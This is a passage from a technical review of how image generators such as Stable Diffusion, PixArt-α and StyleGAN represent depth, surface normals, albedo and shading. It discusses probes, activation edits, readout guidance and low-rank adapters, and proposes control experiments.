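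The evidence for this is a handful of examples, because the team had to make each target by hand. They also shrank the pasted copy as they moved it back, to match perspective. In one example the generated object became smaller with distance, but the network may simply have filled the smaller outline already in the target. In two other examples the object became blurred as it receded. The network could be rendering distant things out of focus, but the same blur would be expected if the probe's direction encoded sharpness rather than distance.

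A cleaner test would change an object's depth while keeping its outline fixed. A researcher could edit the mug's depth from 1 metre to 2 metres without changing its mask, and check that the salience probe gives the same mask before and after. The researcher would then look for changes that distance should cause and blur wouldn't, such as where the mug hides other objects or where its base meets the table. If depth edits reliably produced these changes while the mask stayed the same, depth would have an effect of its own.

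### Removing the information instead of changing it

The successful edits show that changing the activations is sufficient to change the layout, but not that the network needs this representation to produce one. The network might normally set the layout through other activations, yet still respond to large changes in the ones the probe reads.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a removal test for language models, which checks whether a model uses a property that probes can read from its representation. The test neutralises the property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and measures how the model's predictions change. If they hardly change, the model wasn't relying on that information. The paper's experiments confirmed that a model may not use a property even when probes read it well.

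For depth, removal would mean making every cell give the same prediction. If $\bar r$ is the average prediction, the edit is

$$a' = a - \frac{w\cdot a-\bar r}{\|w\|^2}\,w .$$

The probe, which predicted 1 for the mug and 0.25 for the wall, would now predict the same value for both, such as 0.625. The components of the activations orthogonal to $w$ stay the same. A new probe may still find depth along another direction, so the researcher would train one on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until linear probes can no longer predict depth. They would need to do this at all the relevant layers in the same step, because the U-Net's skip connections can carry depth information past any single layer.

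Removing many directions could spoil the picture for reasons unrelated to depth, so controls would again be essential. One would remove the same number of random directions, and another would remove directions that account for as much of the variation in the activations as the depth directions do. If the scene lost its layout only when the depth directions were removed, the network would depend on them. If the layout survived their removal, either the network determines layout in another way or later layers rebuild the missing information.

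### Removal and steering in PixArt-α

Chen and colleagues report no such test for Stable Diffusion. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) removed and steered the representation of another property, the direction from which a camera views two objects, in PixArt-α, a diffusion model with a 28-block transformer. Ding rendered scenes containing a red and a blue sphere and adjusted the camera so that the spheres' centres always landed on the same two pixels. This meant a probe couldn't use their positions in the image to predict the viewing direction.

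In PixArt-α, the viewing direction $\alpha$ corresponds to a plane in the activations, with one axis for $\cos\alpha$ and another for $\sin\alpha$. The plane is clearest at block 6. To remove the viewing direction, Ding replaced each activation's two coordinates in the plane with their training average, then used linear decoders at later blocks to predict the direction. Ding also rotated the coordinates by 180 degrees, so that they pointed to the opposite view. In the table, random guessing would give an error of 90 degrees.

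| Edit at block 6 | Error at block 7 | Error at the last block | Change in the noise prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7° | 7.1° | 0 |
| Remove the viewing-direction plane | 36.6° | 13.1° | 3.75 |
| Remove six other directions with at least as much variance | 8.8° | 8.2° | 14.28 |
| Remove a random plane | 7.0° | 7.0° | 0.68 |
| Rotate the viewing-direction plane by 180° | 95.2° | 28.8° | 2.61 |
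| Make a shift of the same size in a random plane | 27.1° | 11.0° | 1.71 |

Removing the plane increased the error in the viewing direction far more than removing six other directions did, even though the second edit disturbed the model's output almost four times as much. This is good evidence that later blocks get much of their information about the view from this plane. The error falls back to 13 degrees by the last block, so they have other sources too.

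The last row shows why comparing only with unedited activations can be misleading. A shift in a random plane raised the error at block 7 from about 7 to 27 degrees, which on that comparison alone would look like a meaningful effect of the plane.

Steering the generated image failed. Ding took 16 rendered images, ran the sampler backwards to recover their noise, and regenerated them while holding the plane at the coordinates of a different view. Ding analysed only the eight images that the procedure reproduced faithfully without the edit. The edits were meant to rotate the view by 90 and 180 degrees, but it moved by at most 7 degrees. Instead, they changed the shadows, the material of the spheres and the texture of the ground.

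Ding also tried changing the latent to make a readout of the viewing direction match a requested view. At one setting, the readout came within 10 degrees of that view, but the image kept its original viewpoint and the spheres just changed colour. The spheres filled 5% of the latent but received 42% of the gradient, because the readout used only their activations. Recolouring them was an easier way to change the readout than rotating the floor and all the shadows.

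These results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who edited every position in the picture and found that TRACER and MiDaS detected the new layout. Ding edited only small squares inside the two spheres, which may be too little to turn a whole scene. Ding also edited a different property, viewing direction, in a different network, PixArt-α, and probed Stable Diffusion 1.5 without editing it. But the PixArt-α experiment shows that a property can fail to give control over the image even when it is easy to decode and passes from one block to the next through a known plane. The effect of removing a property also needs to be tested on the finished picture, since Ding measured it only on later activations and a single noise prediction.

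### Other ways to steer through a readout

Three other methods use gradients from a readout to influence generation. *DAG* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2022) is meant to make generated scenes more geometrically plausible. *Readout Guidance* (2023) lets a user specify a depth map, a human pose or a set of edges for the picture. Hong and colleagues added steering to DiffusionBrowser's video previews.

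| Method | What the gradient changes | Readout | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Activations of Stable Diffusion | One matrix per layer and step | A shifted mask or depth map |
| Kim and colleagues | The noisy image, in models that work on pixels | Small nonlinear networks, applied to each pixel | None set by the user |
| *Readout Guidance* | The noise prediction of Stable Diffusion, and so the next latent | Small convolutional network | A map that the user supplies |
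| Hong and colleagues | Activations of the video model Wan 2.1 | Four-branch convolutional decoder | An altered version of the preview |

Kim and colleagues trained two depth readouts on the same model, one using activations from five blocks of the U-Net and the other using a single block. The first was more accurate, so they treated its output $d^S$ as the correct depth and compared it with the weaker prediction $d^W$. At each step, they moved the noisy image in the direction that reduces

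$$L = \|d^S - d^W\|^2 ,$$

while treating $d^S$ as fixed. The idea is that a scene with clear geometry should be readable from either set of activations. They combined this with a second form of guidance, which uses another diffusion model, trained only on depth maps, to push the predicted depth towards something typical.

To score the results, they ran a depth network on 5,000 generated pictures and measured the distance between the distribution of these depth maps and that of depth maps from real photographs. With both forms of guidance, this distance fell from 15.71 to 13.93 for bedrooms, but only from 17.69 to 17.31 for churches. The same type of network, DPT, had supplied the training labels for the readouts, so guidance may partly have favoured pictures that suit DPT.

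A separate test is more persuasive. A new depth estimator trained on the guided pictures put 77.5% of pixels within 25% of the correct depth on indoor photographs, compared with 72.6% after training on unguided pictures. The guidance seems to have made the generated bedrooms more useful as depth training data, but it can't move a particular object to a particular place because it has no target layout.

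*Readout Guidance* does have a target. Its readout $f$ combines activations from several layers in the second half of the U-Net, and the depth version was trained on photographs labelled by MiDaS. During generation, the method compares the readout with the user's map $r$ and adjusts the noise prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \lambda\,\nabla_{z_t}\, d\big(r, f(z_t)\big) .$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two maps and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The gradient points in the direction that increases the distance. Since the sampler removes the predicted noise, adding the gradient to that prediction moves the latent towards a better match. For depth, pose and edge maps, the method adds the gradient only in the first 50 of 100 steps, so that it doesn't interfere with fine detail later.

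The readouts need little training data, and one for human poses worked with as few as 100 labelled pictures. Adding pose guidance to T2I-Adapter, an existing control method, multiplied the proportion of correctly placed body points by 2.3 under a strict threshold. The paper shows example pictures that follow the requested depth map. It also reports that guidance can produce cartoonish or unrealistic pictures that satisfy the readout, especially when the gradient is too large.

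Neither form of guidance tests whether the generator uses its depth activations, because guidance would work just as well if the rest of the generator ignored them. The gradient passes backwards through the network to the image or latent, and guidance can make any change there that improves the readout. The changed latent then affects the whole network, including parts that the readout never used. The first guidance of this kind took its gradients from a separate image classifier, so it worked even though the generator had no access to the classifier's activations.

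Like Chen and colleagues, Hong and colleagues changed the activations directly, so their steering is closer to a test of mechanism. It is also one of the few interventions to cover surface normals and base colour. They froze their preview decoder, edited the preview, and used gradient steps to change the activations until the decoder produced the edited version. They shifted one group of similar base colours towards another, strengthened the edges in the depth map, and reversed the vertical component of the normals. They made these edits after about 10% of the denoising steps.

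In their examples, a car on a sunny road changes colour while the lighting and texture stay much the same, and edits to depth and normals change the shapes in the video. They give no scores for the steering and do not compare it with random edits. The decoder is nonlinear, so the direction of the edit depends on the starting activation, and there is no single vector to test or remove.

Some of Hong and colleagues' edits failed. A sphere they added through the activations dissolved over the following steps. They also couldn't remove half of a depth map or turn normals to face a physically implausible direction, and they couldn't always produce precise colours. They suggest several causes, including a small base model with a limited grasp of three-dimensional structure and a decoder that gives unreliable gradients on unfamiliar activations. Under the second explanation, the activation can change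 enough for the decoder to output a sphere without representing one for the rest of the network.

The colour edits are weak evidence about albedo in particular. A direction that controls ordinary colour would also turn the car from red to blue, and the highlights and shadows would stay in place as long as the edit changed hue more than brightness. A stronger test would try to darken the car's base colour without changing the light, then check whether the car's shading kept its proportions and whether the light it reflected onto the road dimmed.

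## How low-rank adapters turn the generator into a predictor of intrinsic images

A linear probe can recover only what can be computed as a weighted sum of the features at each position, which gives poor maps of surface normals. Another approach is to make the generator output the map through the same layers and decoder that normally produce a picture. Researchers first did this with StyleGAN, an older type of generator that makes a picture in a single pass instead of removing noise in stages.

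### Shifts in StyleGAN's latent space

StyleGAN turns a random vector into a code $w$, and a second network $G$ turns the code into a picture, $G(w)$. In *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023) looked for a single shift $d$ for each property such that, for every picture $G(w)$, $G(w+d)$ is the map of that property.

To find the shift for depth, they generated about 2,000 scenes, ran an existing depth network on them, and adjusted $d$ until $G(w+d)$ matched that network's maps as closely as possible. They kept StyleGAN's weights fixed. About 200 scenes were often enough, and each search took less than two minutes on one GPU. They found shifts for normals, albedo, shading and the outlines of particular objects in the same way.

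Measured against the maps from ZoeDepth, the network that had supplied the targets, StyleGAN's depth maps had an average error of 0.102, while those of four other depth networks had errors between 0.124 and 0.139. This comparison favours StyleGAN because the search had fitted StyleGAN's shift to ZoeDepth's maps. For normals, StyleGAN's error was 0.083, compared with about 0.050 for the other networks.

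The albedo and shading results are more surprising. Bhattad and colleagues searched for the two shifts separately, yet in their examples, multiplying the resulting albedo and shading maps gave a closer match to the original picture than multiplying the maps they had used as targets.

As a control, they looked for a shift that would swap the left and right halves of the picture, and found none. This shows that a shift can't produce every transformation. But swapping halves moves content across the frame, whereas an intrinsic map keeps every edge in place. A harder control would be a map with the right edges but no physical meaning, such as an arbitrary recolouring of the objects.

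The method doesn't work on photographs. A researcher would first have to find a code $w$ that reproduces the photograph, and the shifts aren't reliable for codes found with existing techniques.

Stable Diffusion has no single code like $w$, and nobody had found comparable shifts for diffusion models. The closest equivalent is probably the text input. In *Intrinsic Lora*, another title for their *Generative Models* study, Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023) tried two methods that learn a new text input from examples while the network stays fixed. Both gave poor surface normal maps. They also tried InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion trained to follow editing instructions. When asked to turn a photograph into a normal map, it returned almost the same photograph. Their own method therefore makes small changes to the network's weights.

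### From a picture to a map in one pass

Du and colleagues use Stable Diffusion 1.5 as follows:

1. Encode the picture into a latent, without adding noise.
2. Feed the latent to the U-Net with the prompt "surface normal", "depth", "albedo" or "shading".
3. Run the U-Net once, with a small trained correction, called an adapter, on the weight matrices of its self-attention and cross-attention layers.
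4. Treat the output as the latent of a map, and turn it into an image with the usual decoder.

The U-Net normally predicts noise, but its output has the same shape as a latent, so the decoder can process it. The method also relies on each of these maps fitting into a colour image. A surface normal, for example, has three coordinates, which can take the place of red, green and blue.

Each property has its own adapter, trained on pictures paired with pseudo-labels. Omnidata-v2 supplied the normals, ZoeDepth the depth, and *Paradigms* the albedo and shading. If $x$ is the picture, $m$ its target map, $y$ the prompt and $T$ the noise level, training minimises

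$$\big\|\,\epsilon_{\theta+\Delta}(\mathcal{E}(x),T,y)-\mathcal{E}(m)\,\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta$ for the adapter. Only $\Delta$ changes. The error is measured between latents instead of pixels. For normals in other generators, the team also penalised the angle between predicted and target directions, but an angle between two latent vectors has no clear physical meaning.

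The U-Net also takes a noise level as input, although the picture here is clean. Du and colleagues set it to full noise and got equivalent results with zero noise.

### The correction to each matrix

An attention layer multiplies the activation $a$ at each position by one matrix to get the query, and by others to get the key and the value. For each such matrix $W$, the adapter adds a correction:

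$$o = Wa + W_u W_l\, a .$$

If $W$ has $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, then $W_l$ has $r$ rows and $d_2$ columns, and $W_u$ has $d_1$ rows and $r$ columns. The rank $r$ was 8 in the main experiments. $W_l$ reduces the activation to eight weighted sums, like those a linear probe computes. $W_u$ then adds each sum to the layer's output along that sum's own direction.

Training starts with $W_u$ at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as it did without the adapters. $W_l$ has to start with nonzero values because each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix as a factor. If both were zero, neither would ever change.

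At Stable Diffusion's finest resolution, the self-attention matrices are 320 by 320, with 102,400 weights each. A rank-8 correction to one of them has $320\times 8 + 8\times 320 = 5{,}120$ weights, a twentieth as many. The whole adapter has 1.59 million weights, or 0.17% of the 943.2 million in the U-Net and autoencoder together. This total matches the number of weights needed for rank-8 corrections to four matrices (for queries, keys, values and output) in each of 16 self-attention and 16 cross-attention layers. The readout networks in *Readout Guidance* are about five times larger than the adapter.

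Training took about 15,000 updates with four pictures each for normals and depth, and roughly half as many for albedo and shading.

### Accuracy on photographs

Du and colleagues trained the adapters for normals and depth on 4,000 photographs from DIODE, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with measured geometry. The training targets were pseudo-labels from another network, but the test scores compare the adapters' predictions with the measured geometry.

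| Method | Normals, mean error | Normals, median error | Depth, RMSE | Depth within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labelling networks: Omnidata-v2 for normals, ZoeDepth for depth | 18.90° | 13.36° | 0.2693 | 47.56% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with adapter, one pass | 20.31° | 12.54° | 0.2046 | 44.90% |

The adapter roughly matches the networks that supplied its labels. For normals, its median error is lower but its mean error is higher, so it is slightly better at a typical pixel but makes more or larger bad errors. The pattern is reversed for depth, where the adapter has a lower RMSE, which depends heavily on the largest errors, but puts fewer pixels within 25% of the true depth.

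The first version of the paper reported the depth errors as a tenth as large, so their scale is uncertain. In both versions, though, the adapter's squared error is about 42% lower than ZoeDepth's.

The adapter can outperform ZoeDepth, the network that produced its training labels. Du and colleagues suggest that the generator's implicit geometry may be more accurate than what ZoeDepth learned. A simpler explanation is that the adapter averages out ZoeDepth's errors. If ZoeDepth places some walls too near and similar walls too far, with no pattern that the adapter can learn, minimising the squared error leads the adapter to predict a depth in between, which is closer to the truth than most of the labels. The adapter also trained only on DIODE photographs, so it could specialise in scenes like those in the test.

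The advantage in median surface normal error is also small, at 0.8 degrees. Changing the adapter's rank or the number of training images shifted the mean error by more than that.

### Albedo and shading

DIODE has no measured albedo or shading, so Du and colleagues tested these adapters on 1,000 pictures generated from various prompts. They again compared the results with the output of *Paradigms*, so the scores measure agreement with the labelling procedure, not accuracy.

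They also trained adapters for several other generators and judged the quality of the maps by eye. VQGAN is the older generator that Zhan and colleagues also tested, and StyleGAN-XL is a larger version of StyleGAN. ImageNet is a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object.

| Generator | Pictures | Albedo, RMSE | Shading, RMSE | Judgement of the albedo and shading maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
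| VQGAN | Faces | 0.0345 | 0.0106 | High quality |
| StyleGAN-v2 | Faces | 0.0283 | 0.0110 | High quality |
| StyleGAN-XL | Faces | 0.0287 | 0.0125 | High quality |
| StyleGAN-v2 | Bedrooms | 0.0270 | 0.0074 | High quality |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet objects | 0.1065 | 0.0119 | Failed |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, one pass | Various prompts | 0.0487 | 0.0118 | High quality |

The shading score can't be used to tell success from failure. Stable Diffusion's error of 0.0118 is practically the same as the 0.0119 of StyleGAN-XL on ImageNet, whose shading maps Du and colleagues describe as failures. The two errors were measured on different images, and almost any map would have a low error on images with even shading. Unless we know how much the shading labels vary, 0.0118 is little evidence that the adapter recovers shading. The example maps are better evidence, though they are selected.

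The albedo score does separate the failure from the successes, but, as with the base-colour probes on Wan 2.1, it needs a comparison with the unaltered picture. If the unaltered picture had an error of 0.06, an error of 0.0487 would mean that the adapter removes some of the lighting, but if it had an error of 0.05, the adapter would have achieved almost nothing.

The normals scores from these generated pictures are also odd. Stable Diffusion's median error is 23.64 degrees and its mean is 16.63, and the median is higher than the mean for every generator in this test. A few very bad pixels usually pull the mean above the median, as they do on DIODE, so the DIODE results are the safer guide to normals.

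### How small the adapter can be

The team varied the rank, the number of labelled images and the choice of layers, always testing surface normal prediction on DIODE. The table gives the mean angular error for each rank with 4,000 labelled images, and for each number of images at rank 8.

| Rank | Error | Training pictures | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.28° | 250 | 27.73° |
| 4 | 22.57° | 1,000 | 22.22° |
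| 8 | 20.31° | 4,000 | 20.31° |
| 16 | 21.17° | 16,000 | 21.26° |
| 32 | 21.84° | 24,895 | 21.64° |

A rank-2 adapter has only 0.4 million weights, or 0.04% of the model, and its error is two degrees higher than the rank-8 adapter's. Above rank 8 the error rises slightly. The rise could come from overfitting to the labelling network's mistakes or from variation between training runs, but not from a lack of capacity, because a rank-32 correction can reproduce any rank-8 correction by setting the extra weights to zero. Rank 4 does worse than rank 2, which suggests that variation between runs is around half a degree or more.

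The number of training pictures has a similar effect. Most of the improvement comes between 250 and 1,000, and going from 4,000 to nearly 25,000 makes the result about a degree worse. The adapter needs few labels, but it is learning to reproduce the output of Omnidata-v2, which was trained on more than 12 million.

The main result uses rank 8 and 4,000 pictures, the best setting in both columns. If Du and colleagues chose this setting using these scores, which come from the DIODE evaluation images, 20.31 degrees is slightly optimistic.

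*INTRINSIC LORA*, a workshop version of the paper by Du, Kolkin and colleagues, also gives the errors for adapters on only some of the layers. The number of weights in each case follows from the layer sizes.

| Layers with adapters | Weights added (calculated) | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the U-Net | 0.58 million | 36.71° |
| Lowest point between the halves | 0.16 million | Training never converged |
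| Second half of the U-Net | 0.86 million | 32.25° |
| Cross-attention layers throughout | 0.80 million | 23.72° |
| Self-attention layers throughout | 0.80 million | 21.70° |
| All attention layers | 1.59 million | 20.31° |

An adapter's position matters far more than its size. Adapters in the second half of the U-Net have slightly more weights than adapters on all the self-attention layers, yet their error is more than ten degrees higher. Even rank-2 adapters on all these layers, with half as many weights, do much better. Adapters in the first half alone do about as badly as adapters on a network with random weights.

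The shortcuts between the two halves may explain this. They carry fine detail from the picture directly to the second half, including wood grain and printed patterns, which a normal map shouldn't contain. An adapter at the lowest point can't affect what the shortcuts carry, and it works on a grid of only 64 cells. An adapter in the first half can change what they carry, but the unmodified second half still processes it as it would to predict noise.

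The depth probes, by contrast, reached their best scores with a single layer in the second half of the network. A probe only has to pick out depth from the other information in an activation, but an adapter also has to keep that other information out of the output.

Adapters placed only in the cross-attention layers can't move information from one position to another, because cross-attention draws only on the text, here the same short prompt for every picture. Any comparison between the mug and the table behind it has to happen in layers that keep their original weights. An error of 23.72 degrees under this restriction suggests that those layers already gather much of the context, although they now do so from altered activations.

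### Several denoising steps instead of one

A single pass gives rather soft maps. Stable Diffusion makes sharp pictures by refining them over many steps, so Du and colleagues also tried generating maps this way. These maps were sharper, but they no longer lined up with the photograph, and their colours shifted.

The misalignment probably arises because each step starts from the previous step's result. After the first step, the network receives a half-finished map instead of the photograph, so it has no reference for correcting an edge that has moved by a few pixels. The augmented version of the method fixes this by giving the U-Net the photograph's latent at every step, alongside the noisy latent of the map. The U-Net therefore needs extra input channels. According to the project's code documentation (*intrinsic lora*), their initial weights come from InstructPix2Pix, which also takes an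 image as input.

Colour shifts are a serious problem in a normal map, because the colours encode the direction each surface faces. The usual encoding turns each coordinate $n$ of the normal into the colour value $(n+1)/2$, so a surface facing the camera, with normal (0, 0, 1), has the colour (0.5, 0.5, 1). If the whole map turns slightly redder and this colour becomes (0.6, 0.5, 1), the first coordinate changes from 0 to 0.2 and the surface appears tilted by 11 degrees.

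Du and colleagues trace the shift to Stable Diffusion's known preference for medium brightness, which comes from never seeing pure noise in training. Changing the schedule so that it ends in pure noise would fix this, but it doesn't work for a network that predicts noise. At that level the input is the noise, so the network could return it unchanged and learn nothing about the picture. Stable Diffusion 2.1 predicts a different quantity:

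$$v = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 .$$

At pure noise, $\bar\alpha_t$ is zero and $v$ equals $-z_0$, so the network has to predict the clean latent, including its overall brightness. The augmented version therefore uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of 1.5.

It corrected the alignment and greatly reduced the colour shift, but it still scored worse than the single pass on photographs.

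| Version | Normals, mean error | Normals, median error | Depth, RMSE | Depth within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.31° | 12.54° | 0.2046 | 44.90% |
| 25 steps, augmented Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 23.74° | 19.08° | 0.2651 | 43.19% |

The median error for normals rises by 6.5 degrees, but the mean rises by only 3.4. A few badly wrong regions would raise the mean more than the median, so the extra error seems to be spread across most of the map, as it would be if a colour shift remained.

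Sharper maps can also score worse simply because they use one plausible value at an uncertain pixel instead of the average. Suppose a pixel at the mug's edge is equally likely to belong to the mug, with inverse depth 1, or to the wall, with 0.25. A single-pass model trained on squared error tends to output the average, 0.625, which is wrong by 0.375 either way, a squared error of 0.14. A sampler picks one of the two values, so it is right half the time and wrong by 0.75 otherwise. Its average squared error is 0.28, twice as high, even though its map has a crisper edge.

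More steps make little difference. In Du and colleagues' tests, the mean error for normals was 25.83 degrees with two steps, 23.48 with ten and 23.67 with fifty. The guidance scale, which multiplies the difference between the U-Net's predictions with and without the prompt, matters more. People usually raise it to make pictures follow prompts more closely, but in these tests the error was lowest at 3 and rose to 34.12 degrees at 13, as the colour shift grew stronger.

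The two versions differ in base model, inputs and number of steps, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of gradual denoising. *DNF-Intrinsic* (2025), a later paper by other researchers, describes a deterministic method for indoor scenes that doesn't use noise. It uses a second network to recombine the predicted properties into an image for comparison with the original.

### Clean pictures and altered attention

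The single-pass adapter always works on a finished, noise-free picture. During generation, the U-Net receives an almost clean latent only in the last steps, and never with the noise level set to maximum. The adapter's results therefore provide no evidence about when depth, normals or albedo become available during denoising. Setting the noise level to maximum doesn't simulate an early step either, since setting it to zero gave equivalent results.

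Training adapters on noisy latents wouldn't establish when during denoising the generator represents intrinsic properties, because an adapted U-Net, like an overly powerful probe, could estimate the clean image and derive the map from that.

An adapter can also produce the maps during generation. *LumiX* (2026) adds low-rank adapters to FLUX, a newer image generator, so that a prompt such as "a living room" produces a colour picture along with maps of its albedo, incoming light, depth and normals. But training adapters to produce a matching set of maps may change how the network builds the scene, so these maps can't be taken as evidence of how the original model generates images either.

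Nor is an adapter a linear readout. Each correction $W_uW_l\,a$ is linear in the activation, but in self-attention it feeds into the comparison between positions. With corrections $\Delta_Q$ and $\Delta_K$ to the query and key matrices, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ before scaling becomes

$$\big((W_Q+\Delta_Q)\,a_i\big)^{T}\big((W_K+\Delta_K)\,a_j\big).$$

Attention multiplies the activation at one position by the activation at another, then applies a softmax, which makes the result even more nonlinear. A linear probe for normals has to compute which way the side of a mug faces from the activation at a single position. An adapted layer can instead compute it using activations from the rim, the handle and the tabletop. The next layer then receives the altered activations and applies its own correction, and so on through all 32 attention layers.

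The adapted network could therefore produce an accurate normal map even if the original network's activations don't represent normals linearly. That would fit the poor score of Du and colleagues' linear probe. They leave open how Stable Diffusion uses such information when it makes a picture.

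## Whether an adapter reveals what the model knows or teaches it something new

Du and colleagues present their adapters as a way to recover knowledge that Stable Diffusion already has. They would have preferred to extract the maps without any training. Since they couldn't, they kept the adapters and the labelled data small to avoid adding new knowledge. They are more suspicious of full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, because a network that predicts depth well afterwards may have learned to do so during fine-tuning.

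The same suspicion applies to a small adapter. Learning to generate pictures may give a network features, such as edges, object parts and materials, that help with many tasks. Labelled examples could then teach the adapter to turn those features into a normal map that the network never computed.

The adapter's size doesn't show whether it reveals what the model knows or teaches it something new. The adapter is tiny compared with the model, but its 1.59 million weights give it ample capacity to learn something new. The 250 labelled pictures also supply more training data than their number suggests. Each target latent contains 16,384 numbers, which makes about 4.1 million in total, although neighbouring numbers are closely related.

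Du and colleagues compared two ways of getting normals from StyleGAN on 500 generated pictures. The adapter changes the generator's weights, while Bhattad and colleagues' method keeps the weights fixed and shifts the input code. The adapter halved one of the two published errors relative to that method and cut the other by about a third. It may have computed something new, or it may have reached information that no single shift can bring out.

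### Random weights, better generators and DINOv2

As a control, Du and colleagues trained the same adapters on a U-Net with random weights, and the adapters failed to produce usable surface normals. The adapters and the image decoder therefore can't produce them by themselves. But we would expect this failure whether adapters reveal what a model knows or teach it something new, because a random network has neither a hidden normal map nor useful features. A more informative control would be a diffusion model trained only on flat images, such as fabric patterns and printed pages. It would have good visual features, but little in its training would require it to represent which way surfaces face.

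Du and colleagues also compared Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, which share an architecture. The later versions, which had more training, produced better images and normal maps. This is a fairly clean comparison, but more training could improve general features as well as any internal representation of geometry. Three versions would also fall into the expected order by chance one time in six.

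The team found a similar trend in three face generators. They measured picture quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures after an image classifier has processed them. A lower FID indicates better quality.

| Face generator | FID | Weights in the adapter | Normals, mean error | Depth, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | 9.6 | 0.13 million | 19.97° | 0.1819 |
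| StyleGAN-v2 | 3.62 | 0.14 million | 16.93° | 0.1530 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.19 | 0.19 million | 15.28° | 0.1337 |

Generators that make better images also yield more accurate normals and depth here. But the shading error rises as image quality improves, and the albedo error is slightly higher for StyleGAN-XL than for StyleGAN-v2.

Three models are very few for a correlation, and these three differ in much more than quality. VQGAN assembles a picture from a sequence of codes, while the StyleGANs produce it in one pass. The adapters are in different kinds of layer, and the better generators also have larger adapters.

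The scoring may favour the better generators too. Du and colleagues tested each generator on its own pictures, using the output of Omnidata-v2 and ZoeDepth as the correct answer. Those networks are probably less reliable on distorted faces, so a weaker generator could get a worse score even if its maps fitted its faces perfectly.

DINOv2, which can't generate images, is a more revealing comparison. Du and colleagues added adapters and a linear output layer to its largest version and tested it on the DIODE photographs.

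| Network with adapter | Normals, mean error | Normals, median error | Depth, RMSE | Depth within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.31° | 12.54° | 0.2046 | 44.90% |
| DINOv2 | 19.74° | 13.72° | 0.2094 | 44.32% |

The scores are about equal, although DINOv2's maps had visible breaks. Du and colleagues conclude that intrinsic images are a natural by-product of learning to generate images well. That may be right, but a small adapter can clearly also produce these maps from features learned without training to generate images.

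The kind of training still matters a great deal. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) tested depth readouts on many frozen networks, including three with the same architecture and training images. On indoor photographs, the readouts were within 25% of the true depth for 67.9% of pixels with MAE, 80.4% with DINO and 83.9% with iBOT. MAE, which did worst, is the closest of the three to an image generator because it learns by filling in missing pixels. Training a network to produce pixels therefore doesn't guarantee that depth will be easy to read from it.

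### Probes, adapters and full fine-tuning on the same labels

Du and colleagues also trained a linear probe, an adapter and a fully fine-tuned network to predict surface normals from the same numbers of labelled pictures. The table gives their mean angular error on DIODE.

| Labelled pictures | Linear probe | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.10° | 27.73° | 34.40° |
| 1,000 | 28.45° | 22.22° | 25.19° |
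| 4,000 | 28.52° | 20.31° | 28.03° |
| 16,000 | 28.22° | 21.26° | 27.39° |

The adapter is only 1.4 degrees better than the probe with 250 pictures, but 8.2 degrees better with 4,000. The probe barely improves with 64 times as many labels, so it must be limited by its input features or by how little it can compute from them.

Even an adapter that only picked out existing information would need more labels than a probe, because it has 1.59 million weights to set, whereas a probe for three coordinates has at most 3,840. The adapter's improvement is therefore not necessarily a sign that it learned something new from the labels.

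Full fine-tuning can make any change that an adapter can make, so its higher errors must come from how it was trained. Its error even rises by almost three degrees as the number of pictures increases from 1,000 to 4,000. Possible reasons include overfitting and an unsuitable learning rate.

Ke and colleagues got much better results by fine-tuning the whole U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2 for their *Marigold* normals model. Its mean error on DIODE was 18.8 degrees, compared with 20.6 for Omnidata-v2 in the same evaluation. In Du and colleagues' evaluation, Omnidata-v2 scored 18.90 degrees and full fine-tuning never got below 25. The comparison isn't controlled, because Ke and colleagues had 77,000 computer-generated images with exact labels, but it makes Du and colleagues' fine-tuning results a poor guide to what the method can do. The adapter probably did better than fine-tuning in their evaluation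 because restricting the changes to the model helps when labels are scarce and imperfect. That would help whether the adapter was revealing a map or learning to make one.

### Scattered information or new computation

Du and colleagues think the probe scores poorly because it reads one layer at a time, while the information is spread throughout the network. In the picture of the red mug, one layer might represent how far each surface tilts upwards, and another how far it turns to the left or right. A probe on either layer would miss half the answer, but an adapter that works in all the attention layers could combine both parts.

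The other possibility is that no combination of layers encodes the normals linearly. For instance, the layers might represent only distance, and the adapted attention layers would then compute the normals from it.

The two methods also produce their maps differently. The adapter's output goes through Stable Diffusion's image decoder, which can produce sharp edges, while a probe like Chen and colleagues' enlarges a coarse grid by interpolation. This difference could explain part of the eight-degree gap.

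An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a linear probe all the layers at once:

1. Run the frozen U-Net on the 4,000 photographs, record the outputs of all 16 self-attention layers, and enlarge them to the 64 by 64 grid of the latent. Each position then has 12,480 numbers.
2. Train a single matrix to predict the four numbers of the normal map's latent at each position, and decode the result with the usual decoder. The matrix has 49,920 weights, about a thirtieth as many as the adapter.
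3. Train a second matrix that also reads the eight surrounding positions. It has 449,280 weights, still less than a third of the adapter's total.
4. Repeat both on a U-Net with random weights.

If the first matrix gets close to 20 degrees on the trained network and does badly on the random one, the information was already there, and Du and colleagues are right that it was scattered. If only the second succeeds, the original network probably represents something like depth, and the readout computes the normals from differences between neighbours. If both stay near 28 degrees, the adapter's advantage comes from nonlinear computation. This last result would favour the view that the adapter teaches the model something new, but it wouldn't prove it, because the original network might already do some of that computation in a form that no linear readout can detect.

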